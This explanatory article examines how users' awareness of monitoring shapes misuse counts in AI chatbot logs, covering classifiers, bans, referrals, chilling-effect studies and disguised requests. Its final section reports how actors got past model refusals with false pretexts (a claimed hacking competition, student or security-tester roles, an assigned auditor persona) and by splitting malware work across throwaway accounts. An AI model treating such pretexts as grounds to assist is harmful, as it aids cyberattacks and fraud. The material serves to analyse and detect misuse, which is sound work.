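# How awareness of monitoring changes what misuse looks like in AI conversation logs

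## What AI conversation logs record and how misuse is counted

AI chat services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini keep conversation logs, which contain what users type, what the system answers, and the account and time data for each conversation. Providers search these logs for misuse, meaning use that breaks their rules because the user intends harm or is likely to cause it. The misuse figures that providers publish, such as the number of accounts banned or cases passed to the police, come from these searches.

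Users may change their behaviour because they know or suspect that the provider searches their conversations for misuse. This is an observer effect, a common problem in research on people. It is worse than usual here because the people a provider most wants to count have a reason to hide. Someone planning a fraud may drop the idea, reword the request or take it to another system, and each choice leaves a different trace in the log, or none. To judge a misuse figure, readers therefore need to know what the log contains, who reviews it, and what must happen before a conversation is counted as misuse.

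### What the log holds

A conversation log can contain more than the text of the conversation. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the policies and interfaces of five consumer chatbots. Its inventory of the data covers prompts and replies, uploaded files, voice input, device identifiers, internet addresses, rough location, timestamps, and the "memory" in which some services keep facts about a user. It also includes marks left by automated safety checks. Most of these marks come from misuse classifiers, which are programs, often language models, that flag messages, conversations or accounts as likely misuse. A researcher may therefore receive a log whose text a classifier has already judged.

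Those marks affect how long the text is kept. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a conversation that a user deletes on a consumer plan leaves the company's storage within 30 days. If an automated system flagged it as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. This is a problem for anyone who searches old logs with a better classifier for misuse that the first one missed. Users could have deleted the missed conversations, while the flagged ones are still there, so the old classifier looks better than it was. After two years, there may be a score but no text to check it against.

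Many services also offer "temporary" or "incognito" chats, which don't appear in the user's visible history. Christakis notes that providers generally still keep these chats for a short time to catch abuse. The logs therefore briefly include conversations from users who chose this mode out of caution.

### Who reads it

Software screens conversations before people read them. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that are Claude models prompted or specially trained for the job. Several can run on one conversation at once, each looking for a different type of harm. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists blocklists and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images. Rewording a request may get it past a classifier, but it doesn't change a file's fingerprint. Of the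 15,079 child safety reports that Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists for January to June 2026, 12,614 came from hash-matching, a number that should change little when users rephrase their requests.

Classifiers detect harms that somebody has already defined. To find others, Anthropic's investigators use tools that summarise conversations in bulk. Clio groups similar conversations, while hierarchical summarization summarises single exchanges and then summarises the summaries. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) that these tools and its classifiers together exposed cases including an operator who ran more than a hundred fake social media accounts for political clients.

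People then read some of the conversations, including ones that were not flagged. OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, according to an investigation by the news site 404 Media described in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The contractors do not see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the person. All five providers in Christakis's comparison reserve the right to have people read chats, but only Gemini warned users of this in the interface. Surveys would be needed to find out how many users know it anyway.

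Police and courts can obtain parts of the log. OpenAI releases user data to governments in response to valid legal process, or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 government requests received in the first half of 2026 for data other than conversation content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI had reported 224, 75 and 10 for the previous six months. According to Christakis, logs can also be obtained through civil discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit demand each other's documents.

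Investigators may receive only part of a log. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. He is accused of discussing plans to kill his son. His lawyer denies the charge and argues that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

### From a flag to an action

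OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens after an automated system flags a conversation. A trained reviewer reads the conversation in context, including the account's behaviour over time. If the reviewer dismisses it as harmless or low-risk, nothing happens to the user, although the flag may still be counted in statistics. If the reviewer finds a bannable offence, OpenAI disables the account and may also ban the user's other accounts. It can send a warning for lesser breaches. Signs of serious real-world harm lead to a deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police when it judges the risk to other people imminent and credible, even if the user has not specified a target, means and time.

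In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged an account, and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI later told Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that it had shut the account down but had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for a police referral required. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that she had evaded the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police announced her name. OpenAI has since changed its protocol. In a letter quoted in WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), a company vice-president wrote that OpenAI would now refer the first account to the police.

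The same conversations count as one ban and no referral under the 2025 rules, but as one ban and one referral under the 2026 rules, although the user did nothing different. The first account's record stops in June 2025, just as it would if the user had given up.

The referral total in Rijo's headline is hard to use. OpenAI disclosed more than 200 referrals for July to September 2026 but gave no total for any earlier quarter and didn't say how many users or conversations they came from, so nobody can calculate a rate. The company has promised a fuller safety report for early 2027 but hasn't said which measures it will contain.

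### Messages, conversations or accounts

If one account sends 40 harmful messages in 5 conversations, it adds 40 to a count of messages, 5 to a count of conversations and 1 to a count of accounts. All three counts are correct, but they change in different ways when the user becomes wary of monitoring. If the user sends the same messages from five accounts, using a different account for each conversation, the account count rises from 1 to 5 even though the misuse hasn't increased. If the user learns to achieve the same goal in 10 messages, the message count falls by three quarters.

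OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 per cent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The user figure is seven times the message figure, although both count signs of the same condition. These figures concern mental health, but the same arithmetic applies to misuse. OpenAI's figures for suicide, 0.15 per cent of users and 0.05 per cent of messages, are harder to compare because the user figure covers only explicit indicators, while the message figure also includes implicit ones.

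Sometimes misuse involves no single harmful message. One of the people Anthropic banned was trying to break into security cameras, and used Claude for tasks such as tidying up a data-collection tool and improving its interface. An honest programmer might ask for the same things. OpenAI likewise describes signs of risk scattered across otherwise ordinary messages. Such a case can add one to a count of abusive accounts without adding any to a count of harmful messages.

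Official statistics count actions and reports, so the same user or piece of content can be counted more than once. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that if the company removes a piece of content and also closes the account behind it, its European figures show two actions. The figures also include warnings under suspensions. OpenAI notes that it can send the American clearing house for child abuse material several reports about the same user or image.

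Bans are the loosest measure of misuse. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 for the following half-year. The January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million for late 2025, and Anthropic reported 11.4 million for January to June 2026. This nearly eightfold rise cannot be read as an equal rise in misuse, because Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or signing up from an unsupported country (*Safeguards warnings and appeals*), and it gives no breakdown by reason alongside the total. The stated grounds for bans also widened between the 2025 editions, which mention only breaches of the usage policy, and the 2026 editions, which add the terms of service and the regional rules.

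Appeals also don't show how many bans were wrong. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. But appeals amounted to only 3.5 per cent of bans, and people with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal.

### How good the classifier is

Any count that starts from flags is affected by the classifier's errors, since the classifier misses some misuse and flags some harmless use. The invented figures below describe one month at a small service.

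| Conversations | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless use | 240 | 99,560 | 99,800 |
| Total | 400 | 99,600 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of misuse, whether marked or not (200 in 100,000, or 0.2 per cent). The flag rate is the share that the classifier marks, here 0.4 per cent, or twice the prevalence. Sensitivity, which computer scientists also call recall, is the share of real misuse that the classifier marks (160 of 200, or 80 per cent). Specificity is the share of harmless use that it does not mark (99,560 of 99,800, or about 99.8 per cent). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (160 of 400, or 40 per cent).

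Misuse is rare, so even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a million people take a test with 99 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity, it will correctly identify 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it will also flag 9,999 who are healthy.

According to the European Commission, European law requires services to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. If accuracy means the share of all conversations that the classifier judges correctly, it is close to useless for this purpose. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.8 per cent, more than the 99.72 per cent scored by the classifier in the table.

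The provider can work out precision by reviewing the 400 flagged conversations. The 40 missed cases are somewhere among the 99,600 unflagged conversations, so sensitivity and prevalence stay unknown unless someone searches those too. Statisticians can estimate prevalence from the flag rate, but they need a value for sensitivity, which a wary user can change.

### Three reactions to being watched

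Some people don't ask at all, which is deterrence if they had misuse in mind and dropped it because they expected someone to catch or stop them, and a chilling effect if they were afraid to ask a lawful question. Christakis says that uncertainty about confidentiality makes chatbot users censor themselves, though he mostly asserts this rather than measuring it.

Others word or arrange a harmful request so that it looks harmless. They may put it inside a role-play or give a false reason for it, such as study or security testing.

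The rest continue the misuse in another place, account, tool or form, which is called displacement. The Tumbler Ridge killer's second account is an example within one service. A person with the skill and hardware can also run an openly published model on their own computer, where, as Christakis points out, no provider keeps or reviews the conversations.

Suppose the service in the table posts a monitoring notice, a message telling users that it checks their conversations, and flags fall from 400 to 320 the next month. Several changes could explain the drop. Half the misuse may have stopped, so that the classifier catches 80 of the remaining 100 cases and still raises 240 false alarms. Or all the misuse may have continued, with disguise cutting the classifier's sensitivity from 80 to 40 per cent, so that it catches 80 of 200 cases and raises the same 240 false alarms. Half the misuse may have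 moved to a competitor, which would leave the same log as if it had stopped. Or chilling may have led harmless users to avoid the touchy subjects that used to set off the classifier, reducing false alarms from 240 to 160 while all 200 cases of misuse continued as before.

Reviewing every flag by hand would identify only the chilling effect, under which half the flags would be real misuse. The share would be a quarter under deterrence, disguise or departure, so reviewers could not use it to tell those three apart.

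## Finding out what users know and what they stop asking

All of these explanations depend on users having noticed the monitoring and believed it was happening. If they did not, a fall in flags must have another cause, such as a change to the classifier. An analyst has to find out what users know about the monitoring before attributing a change in the log to it.

### What users know

In June 2026 the search company DuckDuckGo asked 1,944 American adults whether they knew six facts about what happens to AI chats. According to DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, 25 per cent knew that courts and police can subpoena chats (demand them by legal order). The other facts included that employers can access work accounts and that company staff can read chats. Overall, 43 per cent of respondents knew none of the six. Even among self-described active AI users, a third knew none.

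DuckDuckGo sells privacy, and its write-up of the survey recommends its own chat service, which it advertises as anonymous, so a finding of low awareness suits the company. The respondents came from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and region but no weighting afterwards. The stated margin of error, 2.2 percentage points, covers only the chance error of a random sample. None of the six facts concerns the automated search for misuse or a company's own decision to call the police. Someone may know that a court can demand their chats and still assume that nobody looks at them until it does.

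People may also know something when surveyed but not think of it while typing. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students write emails and summarise documents in a copy of ChatGPT. In the first session, the students mostly focused on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy, although the material contained sensitive personal details. In the second, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send details such as names or social security numbers, and they became more protective. Every student did the session without the panel first, so practice may explain part of the change. Warning users about personal data is also different from telling them that someone checks their conversations for misuse.

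Other users overestimate how much they are monitored. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 Americans who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Fifteen believed the company would probably keep copies of chats they deleted, whereas Anthropic's stated policy is to remove most deleted chats within 30 days. One participant advised people in states that ban abortion to assume their questions about it went "straight to the authorities". People stop asking questions because of what they believe, so a survey should record wrong beliefs as well as gaps in knowledge.

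The main weakness of any such survey is that it reports an average, which reveals little about a small group of users. If one user in 500 intends misuse, a sample of 1,944 people would contain about four of them. The overall figure would be only 0.2 percentage points higher if all four knew about monitoring than if none did, a difference too small to notice. DuckDuckGo's 25 per cent is therefore compatible with any level of awareness among users who intend misuse.

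Some people who misuse chatbots may know more about monitoring than the average user, partly because they have more to lose. Some have also been banned, and Anthropic's millions of bans in the first half of 2026 gave many people reason to suspect that it monitors use. Technical knowledge seems to make people more cautious too. Only two of the people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed thought every reproductive health topic was too sensitive for a chatbot. Both had technical backgrounds, and only they described more elaborate precautions, such as hiding their IP address. An experienced fraudster probably has more in common with those two than with the average respondent.

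Some people who write alarming things don't know that anyone might read them. If only the people who know about monitoring hide what they are doing, the log will contain too many people who don't know, and an analyst who studies only detected cases will conclude that people planning misuse know very little about monitoring. Surveys would be more useful if they reported awareness separately for people who have received a warning or a ban.

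### Events that may have raised awareness

The date of a survey also matters when interpreting its results. DuckDuckGo's respondents answered between 17 and 27 June 2026. By then they could have read about the Tumbler Ridge case, which became news in February 2026, but not about OpenAI's police referrals for July to September.

They also could not have known about an arrest in Bonita Springs, Florida, that Wilkins (2026) reported on 5 October in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*. The police accuse a woman of telling Claude that she planned to attack a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company informed the police, who charged her with making a written threat. She has not been convicted. According to the sheriff, she said that she had used Claude like a "diary". If so, she did not expect anyone to read her conversations, and the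 news of her arrest may have taught other users to expect it.

People can react to a case that does not involve them. Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, found evidence that internet users held back after people in their social networks received legal notices. A news story about a stranger in Florida may well have a weaker effect, because a stranger is more remote than a friend.

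The relevant date for comparing logs from before and after such an event is the day the news came out. In the Tumbler Ridge case, other users had nothing to react to until months after OpenAI closed the first account. The referral total and the Florida arrest both became public in the last months of 2026, so a drop in sensitive questions during those months could be a response to either or both.

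### What people stopped looking up after June 2013

The best-studied event of this kind predates the chatbots. In June 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden about PRISM and other internet surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to The Intercept (2016), 87 per cent of Americans knew of the revelations. Two studies looked for a change in what people read and searched for afterwards.

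Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, a total of more than 81 million. He chose the articles by matching them to terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. To check that the topics felt risky, he had 415 people rate them online. He asked how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online, and the average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney takes this as a sign that people would avoid the topics, but the average is below the scale's midpoint of 3.

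Average monthly views fell from 2,775,709 before the revelations to 2,249,095 after them, or by 19 per cent. (Penney gives 19.5.) On its own this says little, because a steady decline that began long before June 2013 would also produce a lower average afterwards. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series. This method follows one quantity over many months, fits a straight line to the months before a dated event and another to the months after it, and measures the break between the lines. In words, his model is:

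views = b0 + b1 × month + b2 × after + b3 × months since the event + error

"After" is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards, and "months since the event" stays at 0 until the event. So b0 is the starting level, b1 is the monthly growth before the event, b2 is the sudden jump or drop, and b3 is the change in monthly growth. A chilling effect would make b2 negative, followed by a recovery if the effect soon wore off, or accompanied by a negative b3 if it deepened.

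With one article left out, Penney found that views had been growing by 41,421 a month. They then dropped at once by 693,617, just under a quarter of the May 2013 total, and kept falling by 26,092 a month.

Penney left out the article on Hamas, whose readership rose sharply during the Gaza wars of November 2012 and July 2014, reaching 1.2 million views in July 2014. With that article included, the immediate drop exceeds 30 per cent, but the later decline disappears, and views keep rising after June 2013 much as they had before. Penney reports both versions. Whether the data show a continuing decline or a single drop followed by renewed growth therefore depends on one article out of 48.

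The interpretation of the second line also depends heavily on how the first would have continued. Taken literally, Penney's figures imply that after a year people were opening these articles about 1.5 million fewer times a month than they otherwise would have, a difference equal to half of the May 2013 total. That estimate holds only if the earlier growth would have continued unchecked. The drop in the first month relies much less on that assumption.

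#### The comparison groups

Something else might have affected Wikipedia in June 2013, so Penney ran the same analysis on articles that people should not be afraid to read. He took two groups of articles from other parts of the same government list, one about domestic security agencies and one about infrastructure, such as "Bridge". For the main comparison, he also narrowed the terrorism group to the 30 articles that raters found most sensitive, after removing one more outlier.

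| What readers viewed | Immediate change in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 sensitive terrorism articles | −26% | Yes |
| Domestic security articles, without two outliers | −19% | No |
| Infrastructure articles | −2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Yes |

Views of Wikipedia as a whole fell 15 per cent in the same month, which leaves roughly 10 or 11 points of the drop in views of the terrorism articles that fear might explain. Headlines about a fall of 20 or 30 per cent do not account for this. The subtraction is also rough, because views of the infrastructure articles hardly changed and the general decline evidently did not affect every page equally.

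The security articles are the closest match, and their drop of 19 per cent is uncomfortably near the 26 per cent drop for the terrorism articles. Penney stresses that only one of the two drops is significant. But he fitted a separate model to each group, which doesn't directly test whether the drops differ from each other. His case is stronger when he corrects for the tendency of one month's figure to resemble the last, because the security drop then shrinks to 7 per cent while the terrorism drop stays at 25.

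The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the care of Penney's study but points out that it counted only desktop views of terrorism articles, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That gradual move would not cause a sudden drop in one month, but it could explain part of the long decline that followed. It may also explain some of the contrast Penney draws between falling views of terrorism articles and rising views of Wikipedia as a whole, because his figures for all of Wikipedia cover every platform.

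Readers may also have lost interest in terrorism without being afraid. An article reposted by Strategic Study India (2016) suggests that months of news about the NSA distracted them. It is also plausible that the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, and that this interest subsided in June. Views of the infrastructure and security articles cannot rule this out, because a bombing would have sent few readers to articles such as "Bridge" in the first place. However, views stayed low for more than a year, longer than one would expect a distraction to last.

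#### Google searches

The other study had a better way of separating fear from waning interest. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries using Google Trends, a public index of search volume. Independent raters judged how sensitive each term was. Some terms might interest the American security services, while others would only embarrass the searcher in front of a friend, according to the statistics blog StatsChat (2014). Popular search terms served as a comparison group.

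StatsChat describes a small but definite change in the United States, where searches in general kept growing but searches on words that might interest the government fell slightly. It describes no change in the other countries and calls the press coverage a wild exaggeration. Penney gives the fall as 5 per cent, while another version of the paper puts it at roughly 10 per cent for the terms that raters thought most likely to cause trouble with the government. A figure quoted from the study is therefore clear only if the version and search terms are given with it.

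Sorting terms by observer is the most useful part of the design because, if people had only become more private in general, embarrassing searches should have fallen along with suspicious ones. Google Trends is weaker than Wikipedia's data in that it gives an index instead of actual counts. Still, two studies with different data and comparison groups found drops at the same time in the same kind of topic. Together they make it likely that some people stopped looking things up because of the revelations, and that the true effect was nearer 5 or 10 per cent than 30.

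That figure does not carry over to AI. The 2013 news was about a government and reached nearly everyone, and the behaviour measured was reading or typing a few words. Chatbot users tell a company much more about themselves, and far fewer of them seem to know who can obtain that information. Disclosing more gives them more to fear, but they are less likely to think about it, and nobody has measured the net effect on what they ask.

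The method carries over better. A provider could choose a set of sensitive topics and a set of harmless ones before looking at the data, count conversations per active account on each set, and look for a break on the day news of an arrest appeared. It would need to label the whole period with the same classifier, since changing classifiers that week would cause a break of its own, as would releasing a new model. It would also have to save the counts as it went along, because users delete old conversations and a later count would be too low for the early months.

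### What people hold back from chatbots

There is less direct evidence on chatbots, and most of it is self-reported. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in South Korea who share a subscription to ChatGPT, Claude or a similar service, and interviewed 36. Users on a shared account can see each other's conversations, and the unwritten rules they described were most often about privacy. Despite these rules, 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted to looking at other people's chats.

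Knowing this, they changed what they wrote. One used more formal and polite language because co-users could read every word. Another wanted the chatbot to tell a fortune from a birth date, which would have revealed personal details, and said, "I think about asking, then stop myself." Others asked and then deleted the conversation, or used a temporary chat. Some opened a separate free account for private questions. A few instead wrote for their audience; one polished the wording of English exercises in case a colleague looked.

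The study recruited participants through acquaintances and online communities and does not report how many reacted in each way, so it cannot be used to estimate rates. It does show that the same worry can affect logs in different ways. Polite wording changes the tone of a log but leaves the question in it. Deletion removes the text later, while a second account moves it elsewhere and makes one person look like two. Only the request for a fortune, which was never made, leaves no record at all.

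Kaleva and colleagues found similar habits where the stakes were higher. They chose half of their 18 interviewees from states that ban abortion and half from states that allow it. Fifteen of the 18 had withheld names, health details or other personal information. One wanted to ask about miscarriage but didn't. Another asked only general questions and accepted general answers.

Most participants felt at ease discussing reproductive health with a chatbot until the subject was abortion. In the states with bans, six said they avoided or would avoid asking chatbots about it, mainly for legal reasons, and two had used one or would. In the other states, five would use one and four would not. These numbers are far too small to estimate a difference between states. The study also recruited only people who already used chatbots for reproductive health, so it missed anyone too frightened to do so and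 may understate how many people avoid asking about abortion. A shortage of abortion questions from Texas is therefore poor evidence that Texans have fewer of them.

Vague wording is also poor evidence of bad intent. The interviewee who left out her age and where she lived was protecting herself, but her message would look much like one from someone hiding bad intent.

Interviews cannot show how much people would have written if they had felt unobserved. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) came closer with an experiment on 127 people. Each was assigned either a chatbot that called itself a stranger and promised to forget the conversation, or one that called itself a companion and promised to remember it. Each person had one conversation about hobbies and one about loneliness, on different days.

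People felt more comfortable discussing loneliness with the forgetful chatbot, rating their comfort at 5.98 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the other chatbot. The gap came mainly from those who discussed loneliness in the first session. There was no significant difference in comfort when people discussed hobbies. People rated their own honesty about equally high in both groups. They wrote an average of 86 words to the forgetful chatbot and 73 to the other in the conversations about loneliness, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

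The promise changed how people felt but had no clear effect on what they typed. However, the participants were paid volunteers who knew they were in a study, and nothing they discussed broke any rules. The researchers also logged every message to both chatbots, though they did not read them. The experiment therefore tests whether people mind a chatbot that remembers them, and users who fear being reported to the police may react quite differently.

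Koustuv Saha and colleagues studied the Facebook posts of people who had agreed to share their data with researchers, comparing what they posted after joining the study with what their earlier habits predicted. Song and colleagues cite the work as an example of people changing their posts once they know that someone is observing. Some kinds of people posted less and others posted more, while posts about themselves became rarer. If chatbot users behave in the same way, no single correction factor can show what the logs would have contained if users had not known they were observed. However, friends also see Facebook posts, so self-presentation matters more there than in a private chat.

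### Whom the user is afraid of

These studies concern different observers. The Korean interviewees were hiding from the people they shared an account with. Deleting a chat or using a separate account works well for keeping a conversation from a curious sister, but the provider also runs the separate account and can search it for misuse. People who take these steps may not have thought about the provider at all. An analyst who treats temporary chats as a sign that users fear monitoring by the provider would be including many people who are worried about their families seeing their chats.

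Users' familiarity with an observer can matter more than the observer's power over them. Some interviewees preferred sharing an account with strangers because they felt more self-conscious in front of friends. Song and colleagues also cite research on chatbots in public places, where people joked when friends were nearby, became formal among strangers and were most direct when alone.

Employers are a different case, since they may own the account. One of the six facts in DuckDuckGo's survey was that employers can access work accounts, and two of the people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed worried that health information could harm them at work. People with such worries can ask at home instead, which moves sensitive questions from business accounts to personal ones. A provider that compares the two may then conclude that office workers are different kinds of people from other users, when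 they are just being cautious at work.

Many of the same interviewees feared the company itself, but much of that fear was about how companies make money. Twelve of the 18 worried that companies would sell their data, and several complained about intrusive advertisements. This fear leads people to leave out their name or location but still ask the question. A promise not to train on the data or sell it might reassure them, but it wouldn't reassure someone who fears a ban.

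People stopped asking at all because they feared the state. Nine of the interviewees worried about government surveillance of sensitive conversations, and abortion, the topic most of them wanted to keep away from chatbots, was the one that could lead to prosecution. American searches after June 2013 fit this pattern, since the search terms that declined were those that might interest the government. In practice the company and the state are hard to separate, because a company can receive a subpoena or, as in Florida, call the police itself. Researchers should still ask users about them separately, because a user who thinks the worst outcome is a closed account has much less reason to keep quiet than one who expects a visit from the police.

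### When only harmless users fall silent

In the Wikipedia and Google studies, nearly all the missing searches must have come from people who meant no harm because, as StatsChat observes, there are presumably not enough terrorists in the United States to account for the fall. If harmless users also stop asking an AI system questions, the misuse rate in its logs can rise without any increase in misuse, because harmless conversations make up most of the total against which misuse is measured.

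In an invented example, a service records 1,000 conversations about poisons in the month before an arrest makes the news. Fifty are misuse, and the other 950 are harmless conversations with students, novelists and worried parents.

| What happens after the news | Misuse | Harmless use | Share that is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |
| 30% of harmless conversations stop | 50 | 665 | 7.0% |
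| 30% of harmless conversations and 20% of misuse stop | 40 | 665 | 5.7% |
| 20% of harmless conversations and 40% of misuse stop | 30 | 760 | 3.8% |

In the second row, the prevalence of misuse within the topic rises by two fifths, although misuse has not increased. The headline "A growing share of questions about poisons is malicious" would still be true. The third row is worse because misuse has fallen by a fifth and its share has still risen.

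The rule is easiest to see in odds, the ratio of misuse to harmless use. If a fraction *a* of misuse and a fraction *h* of harmless use stop, then

new odds = old odds × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *h*)

The share of misuse rises whenever *h* is larger than *a*, even if much misuse has stopped. This could easily happen, because a novelist who is curious about poisons can do without the answer, while someone who badly wants to use one may decide to risk asking.

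The effect is much smaller across a whole service, where most conversations are about nothing sensitive. If 200 of 100,000 conversations are misuse and 1 per cent of the harmless ones disappear, the share rises only from 0.200 to 0.202 per cent. Figures for single topics need more care, and they are the ones that tend to alarm people. A provider that publishes such a share should also give the number of misuse conversations and the total, so that readers can see whether the share rose because there was more misuse or because there were fewer conversations overall.

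## Recognising misuse worded to look harmless

People who disguise their requests, unlike those who stop asking, leave a conversation in the logs, but an analyst may read all of it and see nothing wrong. Most of the public evidence of such disguise comes from the threat reports that AI companies publish after banning people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, warns that its cases are the most notable and novel ones the company found, not typical misuse. Reports like this are useful for learning what disguise looks like, but they provide almost no evidence of how common it is.

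### False reasons

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the best-documented case, in which an actor linked to China first asked Gemini plainly to find weaknesses in a compromised computer system. Gemini answered that a detailed reply would not be safe. The actor then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag competition, in which people practise hacking as a game, and Gemini helped. After that, the actor began many requests with the same claim, including requests about phishing and exploiting particular email services. Google's head of threat intelligence, Joyce (2025), adds in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that this went on for several weeks.

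An Iranian state group also ran into refusals while developing malware. It posed as a student finishing a university project or as someone writing a paper on cybersecurity.

A claimed job can also serve as the pretext. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and got Claude's help by presenting the attacks as defensive testing.

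Real competitors and real testers write the same things because they are true. Google concedes that the competition prompts would have been harmless coming from a competitor. How much such a claim should worry an analyst depends on how often honest users make it:

odds of misuse given the claim = odds before × (share of misuse with the claim / share of harmless use with the claim)

Suppose a service records 10,000 conversations about computer security, of which 50 are misuse. In 20 of those 50, the user says the request is for a competition, and so do users in 597 of the 9,950 harmless ones. Misuse is about six times as common among conversations with this claim as among all 10,000 (3.2 per cent against 0.5), yet about 97 per cent of the people who make the claim are telling the truth. These numbers are invented, but real ones probably follow the same pattern, because a liar is more likely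 to be believed when giving a reason that honest people often give.

The order of events helps identify misuse. If 15 of the 20 offenders and 30 of the 597 honest users mentioned the competition only after a refusal, then a third of those 45 conversations are misuse. Honest people also explain themselves after a refusal, so the order is only a reason to read further.

The analyst should next look for a mismatch between the claimed role and the rest of the user's activity. A competition exercise rarely needs weeks of help with phishing. One user in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to be an equipment maker in the American defence sector, but had Claude draft a Chinese-language specification for an anti-torpedo system to win approval from a Chinese manufacturer. In the espionage case, the supposed testers kept up several operations per second, and Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected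 because it was sustained. A provider could also ask a claimed tester to name the system's owner and show the owner's permission, which a genuine tester can do.

Sometimes the user gives the role to the model instead. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that a group it calls UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while the group looked for flaws in routers. Google treats this as a way around the safeguards. But many people tell a chatbot to act as an expert because they think it improves the answers, so the wording alone is very weak evidence of misuse.

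### Purposes left out

When a user gives no reason for a request, there is no false claim to check. In April 2026 a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps, and at least 25,000 real people talked to them in two weeks. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service. Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money.

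A companion app whose customers know they are talking to software would produce much the same log. But the studio advertised its service as fully human, and its developer documentation described a feature that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app.

In other cases the missing purpose appears in another conversation on the same account. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents, tasks that Anthropic calls individually mundane. But the manager also had Claude write briefings for a director that described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. An analyst who samples single conversations would probably draw a mundane one and mark it harmless.

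Misuse is even harder to recognise in biology, because the user may not know the purpose of the work either. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Logs from a similar programme today could consist entirely of sincere messages. The user's employer is only weak evidence of the purpose. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

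Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such highly technical areas, and that providers should offer the most powerful biological capabilities only to users they have vetted. People measuring misuse instead need a third label for conversations that reviewers can't classify. If reviewers find 50 clear cases of misuse and 150 undecidable ones in 10,000 conversations, the misuse rate is between 0.5 and 2 per cent. Forcing the 150 into either category would hide most of that uncertainty.

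### Jobs cut into pieces

The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whom the company named ScopeCreep. The developer signed up with temporary email addresses, used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another. OpenAI caught the activity anyway through its large-scale detection of cyber abuse.

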